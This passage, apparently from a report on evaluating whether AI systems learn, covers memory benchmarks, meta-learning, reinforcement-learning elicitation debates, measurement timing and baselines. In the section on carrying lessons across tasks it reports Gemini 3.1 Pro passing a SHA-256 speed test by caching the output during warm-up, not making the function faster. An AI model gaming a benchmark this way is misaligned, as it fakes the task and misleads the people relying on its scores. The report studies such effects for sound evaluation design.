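| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% ± 3.8 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of its possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true overall but not for every pairing of model and memory system. With Sonnet 4.6, plain context clearly beat the notepad. With GPT-5.4, it beat ACE and the notepad but tied with Mem0, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad had a slightly higher gain. Mem0's results also show why the benchmark needs to report both gain and reward. Mem0 learned as much as plain context but started from a lower stateless score, so its reward was lower.

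The curves for individual tasks show that similar gains can have different causes. In the sales forecasting task, the experienced system's reward rose by the third problem and stayed high. In the database task, much of the gain came from the experienced system avoiding failures that repeatedly left the stateless system with a score of zero. On a set of epidemiological studies, both versions stayed close to zero. The specialists had judged the structure of those studies learnable, but no system learned it. Without that judgement, nobody could tell from the scores whether the systems had failed or there was nothing to learn.

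### Erasing the experience and keeping the work

The stateless baseline works well when every problem is a separate job. It works less well for an agent that spends hours improving a single program, because starting from scratch removes the program as well as the experience. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a study of agents that do AI research and engineering, gives a way to separate the two.

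Seven models worked on tasks such as speeding up code or training a model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. An automatic grader scored each saved version of a program from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution. Near the middle of a run, the researchers split it into two branches that continued from the same program. In one, the agent carried on as before. In the other, they restarted the agent with an empty context, deleted its notes, and removed the comments from its code, because some models record their findings there. They compared only the next version saved in each branch, because an agent that keeps experimenting may rediscover what it has lost.

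Averaged over 32 tasks, the benefit of keeping the experience ranged from −0.013 for Kimi-K2.7-Code to +0.145 for LongCat-2.0. It was positive for six of the seven models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores overall but gained only 0.036. Li and colleagues suggest that it can find strong solutions without much help from earlier experiments. The gain may also be small because they report the raw difference, which leaves less room for improvement when the program is already good.

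The negative result for Kimi is partly due to the design. Experience helped Kimi on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10, but in a few runs the experienced agent saved an unfinished version that scored zero. The design also doesn't remove all experience, because the program itself contains every good setting and algorithm found so far. The comparison therefore measures only the value of what the agent knows beyond its program, such as which ideas have already failed. Some of that knowledge is harmful, and in some runs the experienced agent held on to a premature conclusion or kept polishing a solution it should have replaced.

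Li and colleagues also tested whether experience carries over to other tasks. Each model wrote down lessons from its best run on one task, then attempted related tasks with and without them. The lessons raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093. DeepSeek's lessons emphasised checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and the number of its attempts that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017, but its best score rose by 0.62 on a task to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a digital fingerprint of a file. Using a trick from its lessons, Gemini stored the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, without making the function faster. Experience changed Gemini's behaviour and raised its score, so this counts as learning under the gain formula.

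### The fixed-rule trap

A badly designed measure can do more damage when the goal is to create a system that can learn, because the measure then determines which designs survive. Researchers in neuroevolution, who breed neural networks through mutation and selection, ran into this problem when they tried to evolve networks that change during their lifetimes. A common test is the T-maze, in which a simulated robot goes down a corridor and turns left or right to find a reward. The reward can change sides, so a robot that remembers where it last found the reward has an advantage.

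Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) explain in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* that if learning adds little to fitness, selection tends to favour networks that follow a fixed rule suited to the particular task. This is because evolving such a rule is at first an easier way to raise fitness than evolving the ability to learn.

Suppose a robot makes ten trips in its lifetime, and the reward is on the left for nine robots out of ten. A robot that always turns left collects 9 rewards on average. One that starts on the left and switches permanently if it finds nothing collects 9.9. But evolution is unlikely to produce such a learner in one step, and a clumsy early version that misses 15% of those rewards collects only 8.4, so selection favours always turning left. If the reward is equally likely to be on either side, always turning left collects only 5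 rewards and the clumsy learner collects about 8.1, so selection favours the learner.

*Born to Learn* reports the same pattern in real experiments, where early steps towards learning scored lower than brittle solutions that didn't learn. Even in a changing environment, useful learning can take a long time to appear. In one experiment with 100 networks per generation, fitness stagnated for about 1,000 generations, then jumped when a network evolved that used the reward to adjust its own connections.

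Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues escaped the trap by replacing selection for fitness with novelty search, which keeps networks that behave differently from earlier ones. A half-formed learner behaves differently from a robot that always turns left, so it survives even with a lower score. Novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search in the T-maze. *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010) found that novelty search discovered intermediate behaviours that the fitness-based search missed.

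Sometimes, however, a fixed rule is the correct answer. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a game with two levers and T pulls. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ that stays the same within a game but varies between games, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Individual payoffs also vary around μ by an amount σ_l. The best number of exploratory pulls, n, is the one that maximises

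−n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)],

where E stands for the average over games and μ̂ is the player's estimate of μ after exploring. Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average. In return, the player can use the uncertain lever for the remaining T − n pulls if it looks profitable.

In many cases, the best n is zero. If σ_p is 0.5, the uncertain lever is better in only about 2% of games, so trying it is rarely worthwhile. If σ_p is 10, it is better in 46% of games, but if individual payoffs are very noisy, the player may not have enough pulls to find out whether it is. The boundary between learning and not learning is sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random starting points on games just inside the region where learning is best. Some learned, and others never tried the uncertain lever. A designer who trained only one network could easily draw the wrong conclusion about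 the task.

### Designing tasks that require learning

The trap also appears in meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts how far an object in a picture is rotated from its standard position. For each object, the model gets a few labelled pictures that reveal the standard position. If there are only a few objects in training, the model can memorise their standard positions and ignore the labelled pictures. It then fails on any new object, despite doing well in training.

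Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0.

Here ŷ is the model's answer, D the examples for the task, x the question and θ what the model retained from training. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If this information is zero, the examples add nothing to what x and θ already reveal about the model's answer. A designer can check for this by replacing the examples with those from another task. If the answers stay the same, the model isn't using the examples.

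The usual remedy is to make the tasks conflict, so that no single rule can solve them all. In image classification, a designer can shuffle the labels so that cats are class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next. The model then has to look at the examples to find out which label to use. However, a system that recommends medicines can't learn from randomly shuffled prescriptions, because the link between symptoms and treatment is real. For such cases, Yin and colleagues penalise the model for storing information about the training tasks in its weights.

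*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) says that designing conflicting tasks takes "a tremendous amount of work" because each problem needs a different solution. This supports the weak claim about evaluation work, though it is a judgement from experience, not a measurement of hours.

*Automated Generation of Environments to Test the General Learning Capabilities of AI Agents* (Coleman, Blair and Clune, 2014) reduced this work by having a program generate the tasks. The program creates N small worlds with random rules about where each action leads and what it earns. An agent gets N attempts in each world and only the last counts, so it can explore without losing points. It can't rely on one fixed routine if the worlds require different ones. The researchers reset the agent before each new world so that the order does not affect its score.

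Tasks can also change too often. In the experiments in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), simulated agents evolved to learn faster as their environment changed more often, but the evolved learning rate fell again when changes came too quickly.

Coleman and colleagues note that evolved agents often have one fixed routine for each possible world and try them in turn until one works. Such an agent responds to rewards and reaches a high score even on a well-designed set of tasks, but it already had every routine it uses. It has learned something only if choosing among existing abilities counts as learning.

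### Does reinforcement learning teach or elicit?

The same question divides researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. Some believe this training gives a model new abilities, while others believe it mostly elicits abilities the model already has.

The case for elicitation relies heavily on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

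pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they came from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their result as showing that training often improved pass@1 but did not expand the set of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes shrank it. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%. Pass@1 rises by 58 percentage points, but pass@256 barely changes, because the base model already has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. On another problem, the base model might succeed once in 200 attempts, so its pass@256 is 72%. If training eliminates that rare solution, pass@256 on that problem falls to zero.

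A second argument comes from *Spurious Rewards*, another 2025 study. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the study found that training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The random rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so they could not have taught the model any mathematics. Most of the improvement from random rewards disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

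One of three competing explanations is clipping, a safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the model. Under random rewards, clipping may amplify the model's existing habits, which in Qwen's case include reasoning by writing code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. The evidence for this is that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.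 *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, whose coin-flip training is a version of the same experiment, adds evidence that the input matters. It trained a model with random rewards on strings of random symbols, either preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem or presented alone. Final accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then happen to reinforce.

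Those who think training can teach can reply with the argument in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that reinforcement learning improves small steps a model can already perform, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it could not reach before. Suppose a solution needs eight steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all eight in about one attempt in 15,000, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is under 2%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 43% of single attempts. By the usual test its abilities have expanded, even though it could already perform each step some of the time.

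The example also shows why the choice of k matters. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly find the solution, and a critic could say that training had only made that solution more likely. A large k also makes lucky successes more likely. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of answering a given problem correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer would remove such successes, but grading would take more work.

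*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests the rival explanations more directly, by intervening on a base model while it works on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes what training adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make". If that is right, the trained model may differ from the base model in only a few decisions, but those decisions determine whether it solves the problem.

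Part of this dispute is about facts, such as whether a model had seen the test, and part is about the definition of learning. Under De Houwer and colleagues' definition, a model that gives better answers because correct ones earned rewards has learned, even if it could already answer correctly on occasion. Random-reward training may count too, because repeated mathematics prompts are also a regularity in the environment, but the model would then have learned from the prompts rather than the rewards. An evaluator can separate these effects by using random-reward training as a baseline. Correct rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

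Soderstrom and Bjork's definition is stricter because it requires the improvement to last and to transfer. Qwen's gains from random rewards mostly do not meet these requirements on AIME 2025. The strictest definition counts only problems that the base model could not solve within a stated number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses this definition and gives the base and trained models the same large number of attempts. It argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can produce learning even by this standard.

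A designer can choose among these definitions based on the system's purpose. The mail-order shop gets one answer per message, so raising the success rate from 2% to 60% would be valuable even if the model already had the ability. A laboratory that wants to solve problems its base model cannot solve needs the comparison over many attempts, on problems newer than the model.

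## Choosing when to measure

Even after a designer has decided what counts as learning, measuring the same run at different times can give opposite results. Suppose two learners, A and B, repeat the same kind of job. A scores 20 on its first trial, improves by 5 points each trial until it reaches 65 on the tenth, then stays there. B scores 50 every time.

| What counts | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
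| Trial 10 only | 65 | 50 |
| Total of trials 1–10 | 425 | 500 |
| Total of trials 4–10 | 350 | 350 |
| Total of trials 1–15 | 750 | 750 |
| Total of trials 1–20 | 1,075 | 1,000 |

Only A learns, since B's score never changes. Which agent is better to use depends on what the trials are. If they are practice, the relevant score is A's 65 on the tenth trial. If each trial is a real customer, A's early mistakes count, and B has the higher total until trial 15, when the totals are equal. A leads from trial 16. Treating just the first three trials as practice turns B's ten-trial win into a tie.

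The comparison also depends on how often the job changes. If it changes every 12 trials and resets A to 20, A collects 555 points per cycle against B's 600 and never catches up.

### Scoring a whole lifetime

Animals have to feed themselves while they are still learning how, so biologists also distinguish between final and cumulative performance. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, compare two ways of scoring an individual that learns. Posthumous assessment credits it with its final ability as if it had been born with it. Lifetime assessment adds up its performance from birth to death. If f is inborn fitness and f_L is fitness at the end of life, the average lifetime score is

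F = f + c × (f_L − f),

where c is the share of the eventual improvement that the individual has, on average, over its life.

A point of inborn ability therefore counts in full, and a point of learned ability counts as a fraction c of a point. For an early learner whose improvement follows t^(1/4), with t running from 0 at birth to 1 at death, c is 0.8. For steady improvement it is 0.5, and for a late learner following t^4 it is 0.2. Over ten trials, Learner A has a c of 0.5, so it averages 20 + 0.5 × 45 = 42.5. It matches B when its c reaches two thirds, at trial 15.

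Learning also changes how strongly selection favours inborn ability, because selection responds to relative differences. If two individuals start with scores of 1 and 2 and learning adds 3 points to each, the stronger one's advantage shrinks from 100% to 25%. Paenke and colleagues call this the Hiding effect, and they call the opposite, where learning widens relative differences, the Baldwin effect. If everyone's learning curve has the same shape, lifetime scoring weakens either effect but cannot reverse it.

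If the shapes differ, timing alone can create an effect. Suppose learning triples both individuals' fitness by the end of life. Their posthumous scores are 6 and 3, the same two-to-one ratio as without learning. If the stronger individual learns early (0.8) and the weaker one late (0.2), their lifetime scores are 5.2 and 1.4. If the stronger one learns late and the weaker one early, the scores are 2.8 and 2.6, and the inborn advantage almost disappears. In simulations of such cases, averaged over 100 runs, inborn ability evolved faster than it did without learning in the first case and more slowly in the second.

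When agents are bred, scoring only the last trial puts no pressure on them to start well or learn quickly. Scoring a short lifetime favours candidates that are competent from the start, which can push a search towards fixed rules like the robot's habit of always turning left. A longer lifetime raises c and makes learning more valuable.

### When the clock starts

Two current benchmarks treat exploration in opposite ways. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, divides a player's actions into exploration and execution and takes both from the same count. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

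(human baseline actions / AI actions)²,

up to a cap of 1.15. The human baseline comes from people playing for the first time, so they pay for exploration too. If the human baseline is 20 actions and an agent spends 30 exploring and 10 solving the level, it scores 25%. If only execution counted and both needed 10 actions for it, the agent would score 100%. Later levels have more weight, with the last of five levels making up a third of the game's score, so the result also leans towards what the player has learned by the end.

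Before the launch, ARC Prize expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests.

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the opening of an obscure board game ten times, and only the better of the last two playthroughs counts. The agent knows this, so it can explore in the first eight without lowering its score. To measure how much those eight help, Epoch AI also runs the agent with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as possible from the start. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten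 playthroughs than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three.

Epoch AI could not give its human players both versions, so it compared their first two playthroughs with their last two. Epoch AI acknowledges that this comparison may exaggerate human learning, because people who know that early games don't count may not try to score in them. What players are told about when scoring starts is therefore part of the measurement. In July, Epoch AI also changed its scoring window from the average of the last fifth of the playthroughs to the better of the last two. Under the new rule, the score for a run that ends with 8 and 12 would rise from 10 to 12 without any change in play.

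### Which checkpoint counts

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested agents after every update. Each model's weights stayed fixed, but after each round of games the model revised a collection of tools, strategies and notes that its later instances inherited. The researchers scored each version, from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 20, on held-out games of chess, Go and Hex.

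In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last checkpoint, when an error in making a tool caused its score to drop sharply. Reporting only checkpoint 20 would hide the 19 rounds of progress before it, while reporting only the best checkpoint would hide that the process can undo its own progress. For chess, Singh and colleagues therefore show the whole curve and average checkpoints 16 to 20. In their harder chess condition, each checkpoint's score comes from 12 held-out games, so winning one more game instead of losing it raises the score by 8.3 points, and the highest of 21 such scores would be partly luck.

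Singh and colleagues also measure held-out improvement per $1,000 spent on learning. Averaged over the three board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 only 57, although Fable reached the highest final level. This rate depends on where the calculation stops. An agent that gains 30 points for $100 and then levels off has a rate of 300 points per $1,000, but the rate falls to 100 once the agent has spent $300. To choose a stopping point, they fit a curve to the results and stop at the first checkpoint where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. But the fitted curve cannot fall, so it does not show failures like the one in Go.

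### Testing again later

An agent can stop using a saved file even though the file, unlike a human memory, does not fade. In the harder chess condition, GPT-5.5 used its saved material in at least 96% of relevant decisions from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 8. From checkpoint 9 onwards it did so in no more than half, although the material had not changed. A useful retention test for an agent therefore needs to include other work before the retest, not just a delay. In their survey of self-improving agents, Ren and colleagues recommend tracking how often a system fails tasks it had already solved.

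Ren and colleagues also warn that changes to web pages can quickly wipe out gains measured on fixed copies of those pages. If the environment is likely to change, a test immediately after a change shows how much of the agent's old knowledge still works, and another after some practice shows whether the agent has replaced the rest.

### After the next update

A later test is also useful for systems that train on their own output, because an update changes both the model's current answers and the model that will produce the next batch of training data. An immediate test captures only the first effect. Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Third Eye* by following each update through one more update.

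The researchers used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. In each of 64 runs, the original model attempted training problems and tried to correct its failures, and a program kept only the corrections that passed a check. The researchers then trained three candidates, each on a different pair of these corrections. They continued training from each candidate three separate times, and each time the candidate produced its own corrections and went through another update. This gave 192 candidates and 576 continuations.

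The score was the average change in accuracy from the original model on three sets of questions: problems like those in training, harder or different problems, and general knowledge. The researchers used one group of questions to choose the best candidate in each run and another to score it. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the chosen candidates.

| Model | After the update | After the next update |
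|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

The main comparison pooled the 32 runs of the first two models. The average change was +0.02 points after the first update and −1.76 after the second, a drop of 1.78 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.88). Most of the drop came from Llama-3.2-3B, for which seven of the nine runs that looked beneficial at first were harmful one update later, while none of the eight such runs for Qwen3-4B turned harmful. Without selection of the best candidate, the pooled average was already −0.69 after the first update, so selection had hidden some of the early damage.

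The losses were mostly in the skills the training was meant to improve. Between the two tests, Llama-3.2-3B lost 6.45 points on problems like those in training but only 0.01 on general knowledge. A gate that checked only for forgetting would have missed these losses.

Leaving the model unchanged scores zero by definition, and the chosen updates often did no better. Dutta and colleagues report how many runs had a positive first result for four of the models. By those counts, the chosen update did no better than no update in 39 of 56 runs, even before the second update. They also tried a cautious rule that accepted an update only if it improved the target skill on the selection questions and did no harm on the others. In the pooled comparison, this rule accepted about 22% of the chosen updates and still averaged 0.27 points below leaving the model unchanged, though the interval included zero.

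These results come from an unusual training recipe in which each update presented two corrected solutions a total of 400 times, which may have made the models too specialised. Using fewer training steps did not clearly help, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a benefit. The researchers also could not show that the second update did damage because it followed the first, since each update may have been harmful on its own. *Third Eye* is good evidence for testing after another update, though it only weakly supports the claim that self-training generally makes models worse.

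An agent that is supposed to improve its successors needs another kind of test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that a coding agent's benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. One way to measure an agent's ability to make improvements is to give an earlier and a later version of it the same starting program to improve. In one such test, the results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the researchers called inconclusive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly treats an immediate gain, a lasting gain and a better ability to produce further gains as separate claims that need separate evidence.

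### Learning curves over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through much longer attempts at a single task. The benchmark, from ByteDance's Seed team, has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and formal proof, each with at least 12 hours of work. Agents can submit their work to a hidden grader for feedback. The benchmark also scores their work at regular intervals without showing them the results. Five models attempted each task three times.

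Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely follows a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. With invented values of S_max = 60 points, t_mid = 2 hours and β = 1, the score is 30 after 2 hours, 40 after 4 and about 51 after 12.

Zhu and colleagues derive this shape by treating a task as a network of parts in which each solved part helps to solve its neighbours. If x is the solved share, then

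dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The logarithm comes from assuming that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required.

The average R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.998, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about a point. But a best-so-far score can never fall, and many theories would predict a fairly smooth curve from averaging 134 step-shaped curves that only rise. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The evidence is therefore strong for an S-shape but much weaker for the log-sigmoid specifically.

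The five models ranked in the same order at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours, so the timing of a measurement doesn't always change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 led throughout, with 39.0 points after 2 hours and 51.3 after 12.

Zhu and colleagues claim that the learning speed of leading models doubles about every three months. They define learning speed as the improvement over two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

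Matching the first attempts prevents a model from winning just because it started with a higher score, but it does not separate learning from general ability. A stronger programmer may also submit a rough first version, then score far higher after two hours without having learned much from the feedback. First scores near zero also give little information about how much each model already knew. A faster model can also make more attempts in the same number of hours. Newer models did turn a larger share of their submissions into improvements, which suggests they did not merely make more attempts, but better programming could also explain that.

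Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of experience more directly. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or started afresh every 2 hours and kept its best result. It scored 43.0 when working continuously and 36.1 when restarting. The 6.9-point difference probably understates the value of experience, because the model also learned something within each two-hour attempt. Repeating this comparison for every model in the trend would show how much of the eightfold increase comes from learning, but Zhu and colleagues report it only for Opus 4.8.

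### Fixing the timing before the run

A designer can settle the timing in advance with a short written plan:

1. Decide whether mistakes made during learning have a cost. If they do, count every trial. If practice is free, say how much of it there is and start counting afterwards.
2. Choose the unit of time, such as trials, actions, hours, dollars or updates, and set the length of the test according to how long the system will be in use. If the mail-order shop expects to sort 50,000 messages before it next changes its folders, the total over the first 40 says little about which agent it should use.
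3. Give every system, and every person in a comparison group, the same information about when scoring begins.
4. Name the checkpoint that will count, or the group of checkpoints to average. If the system will go into use at its best checkpoint, choose that checkpoint on the selection set and score it on the held-out set.
5. Schedule a later test after other work, and one after any change in the environment that is likely to happen. If the learner will keep updating itself, test it after at least one further update. Score an unchanged copy at the same times.
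6. Set a stopping rule and decide how to count crashes and unfinished attempts. Singh and colleagues counted unfinished board games as losses, which lowers the scores of agents that run out of time.
7. Date the plan before seeing any results, as Dutta and colleagues did for their main comparisons, and publish the whole curve alongside the chosen score. If the timing has to change later, rerun the older systems or keep their results separate.

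## Choosing baselines and the standard to beat

Even a score measured at the right time means little without a baseline, because the model may have been that good from the start, or extra computing may have made the difference. A baseline removes the learning but keeps one of these other possible causes, such as the starting model or the extra computing. If the baseline scores just as well, that cause is enough to explain the result.

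| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No update | The model could already do the task |
| Full history in the input | Any record of past attempts would have helped as much |
| Fixed retrieval | The reference documents already contained the answers |
| Shuffled feedback or random acceptance | The loop would report a gain whatever the feedback |
| Same budget, repeated attempts | The extra computing did the work |
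| Human performance | None: it shows how good the score is, not what caused it |

### Taking the experience away

The no-update baseline is the stateless run that the gain formula subtracts. How to produce it depends on where the system keeps its experience. For an external store such as a database of notes, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between stopping the agent from writing, stopping it from reading, and emptying the store. An agent that does equally well when it can't read its notes is not benefiting from them. If the experience is in the model's weights, the evaluator has to control the weight updates instead. Clearing a session may also delete the conversation history and the state of the agent's tools along with its memory, in which case a drop in score doesn't show which of them mattered.

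For an agent that rewrites code, the baseline is the code it started from. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can design better training algorithms, runs each project's existing code and the agent's version on the same hardware, with the same time budget and evaluator. Beating a published score would be weaker evidence, because whoever published it may have tuned their system for a different evaluation.

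Researchers disagree about which stateless run to subtract when measuring a system's gain. Asawa and colleagues compare each system in Continual Learning Bench with its own stateless version. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, used six tasks from the same benchmark but compared every method with one plain stateless agent per model and task. Mem0 tied with plain context on GPT-5.4 when each was compared with its own stateless version, but against the shared agent, Mem0 gained 0.140 and plain context gained 0.183. The two studies differ in other details, but a likely reason is that Mem0 has a lower stateless score, which doesn't count against it when that score is its baseline.

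Researchers comparing memory designs need each system's own stateless run as the baseline, because it isolates the effect of experience. Someone deciding whether to install a memory system needs the shared run as the baseline, since that comparison also includes any harm the system does to the agent's performance before there is anything to remember.

Subtracting a shared baseline from every method's score doesn't change their order for a given model and task, but it shows whether each method helped at all. On the benchmark's poker task, Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 1.640 without any memory to 0.952, but raised MiniMax-M3's from −0.135 to 0.623. All six methods that Huang and Ma tested made Gemini worse at poker.

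Huang and Ma also applied the no-update idea to individual memories. They froze what four systems had learned, removed one claim at a time, and ran later tasks five times with and without it. Depending on the system and task, between 12% and 33% of the claims reliably lowered later scores. A system's memory can therefore raise its scores overall even when many of the claims in it lower them.

### More text and better documents

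A memory system selects and summarises past experience, and comparing it with a full-history baseline shows whether selecting and summarising improve on the raw record. Many systems don't beat this baseline. In Huang and Ma's experiments, the baseline, plain context, had a higher overall score than all four older memory and skill systems with two of the four models, tied with the best of them on a third, and scored lower than two of them on the fourth. RIKA beat plain context with all four models, by 0.046 to 0.120, which is better evidence for its design than beating an agent with no history would be.

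Fixed retrieval tests whether the agent only needed access to the right documents. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used it as their starting point in *Learning on the Job*. Their agent handles requests from a simulated bank customer and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. A program checks whether the final database is correct. The agent attempts each of 97 tasks four times, completing one attempt at every task before starting the next round.

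In the no-memory condition, the agent searches the documents but remembers nothing between attempts. In the experience condition, it also learns after each attempt whether it succeeded, and writes itself a lesson. In the instruction condition, it also sees the correct sequence of actions once after each failure. The open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% with experience and 17.0% with instruction. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only in the no-memory and instruction conditions, went from 24.8% to 39.7%.

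| Comparison | Difference in success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experience over no memory, Mistral | +3.9 points | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Instruction over experience, Mistral | +6.7 points | 2.3 to 11.1 |
| Instruction over no memory, Mistral | +10.6 points | 5.7 to 15.7 |
| Instruction over no memory, Sonnet | +14.9 points | 8.8 to 21.1 |

The timing of the gains suggests that memory caused them. On the first attempt, when the memory held little, the three Mistral conditions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks. By the fourth, the experience condition had reached 14 and the instruction condition 23, while the no-memory agent's score stayed about the same.

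It is less certain what the agent learned. Each task appears four times, so the memory might just store the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that it stores general rules of the form "when this happens, do that", that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that each model improved when it was given the other's memory. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% with Sonnet's memory. But stored answers would also help a second model, since the tasks were the same. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not test new kinds of task.

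They also report that the agent given instruction solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the no-memory agent never solved. The researchers chose those tasks because the no-memory agent had failed them, so its score on them is zero by definition. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, so the no-memory agent would probably have solved a few of the 84 in a second run. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

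The study also lacks a baseline that uses the memory agent's extra computing for more attempts. Given four attempts at each task, the agent solved 16 tasks at least once in the experience condition and 13 without memory. If the bank could check each result and try again, it could get most of the gain from experience without any memory.

### Feedback that means nothing

Some loops would show progress even if their feedback were uninformative. A designer can measure this gain by running the same loop with the scores shuffled among the candidates, or with changes accepted at random. Training Qwen with random rewards was a control of this kind, and it reproduced most of the MATH-500 gain from correct rewards.

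A control can also test one component of a system. RIKA uses some claims immediately and waits for more evidence before using others. When Huang and Ma made that choice at random, the score on the database task fell from 0.281 to 0.249. Waiting for more evidence on every claim gave 0.265, so a fixed rule achieved half of RIKA's advantage over random choice.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* includes a proposition about a loop whose proposals are all useless. The loop scores its starting system and N proposals, none of them any better, and adopts each one that beats the current score. If the measurement errors are independent, the expected number of adopted changes is

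1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is 4.2 for 99 proposals. With normally distributed errors, the loop would report an expected gain of 2.51 times their standard deviation. For an agent that is really 70% accurate, a score on 40 messages has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the shop could see an improvement of 18 points from 99 worthless rewrites. On fresh messages the expected gain is zero. Rewrites tested on the same 40 messages tend to make the same mistakes, which usually makes the false gain smaller, and a run with shuffled feedback measures it directly.

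### The same budget without learning

A system that succeeds on 5% of single attempts succeeds at least once in 20 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a system gets 5% of its attempts right, 20 independent attempts at each problem will produce at least one correct answer about 64% of the time. A learning loop that makes 20 attempts at each problem and solves 64% of them has therefore done no better than the original system would have done with the same number of attempts. Using those attempts requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a proof checker. The mail-order shop has no such check for new messages, so its budget-matched baseline takes the most common of nine answers. This method would fail badly if only 5% of the answers were right.

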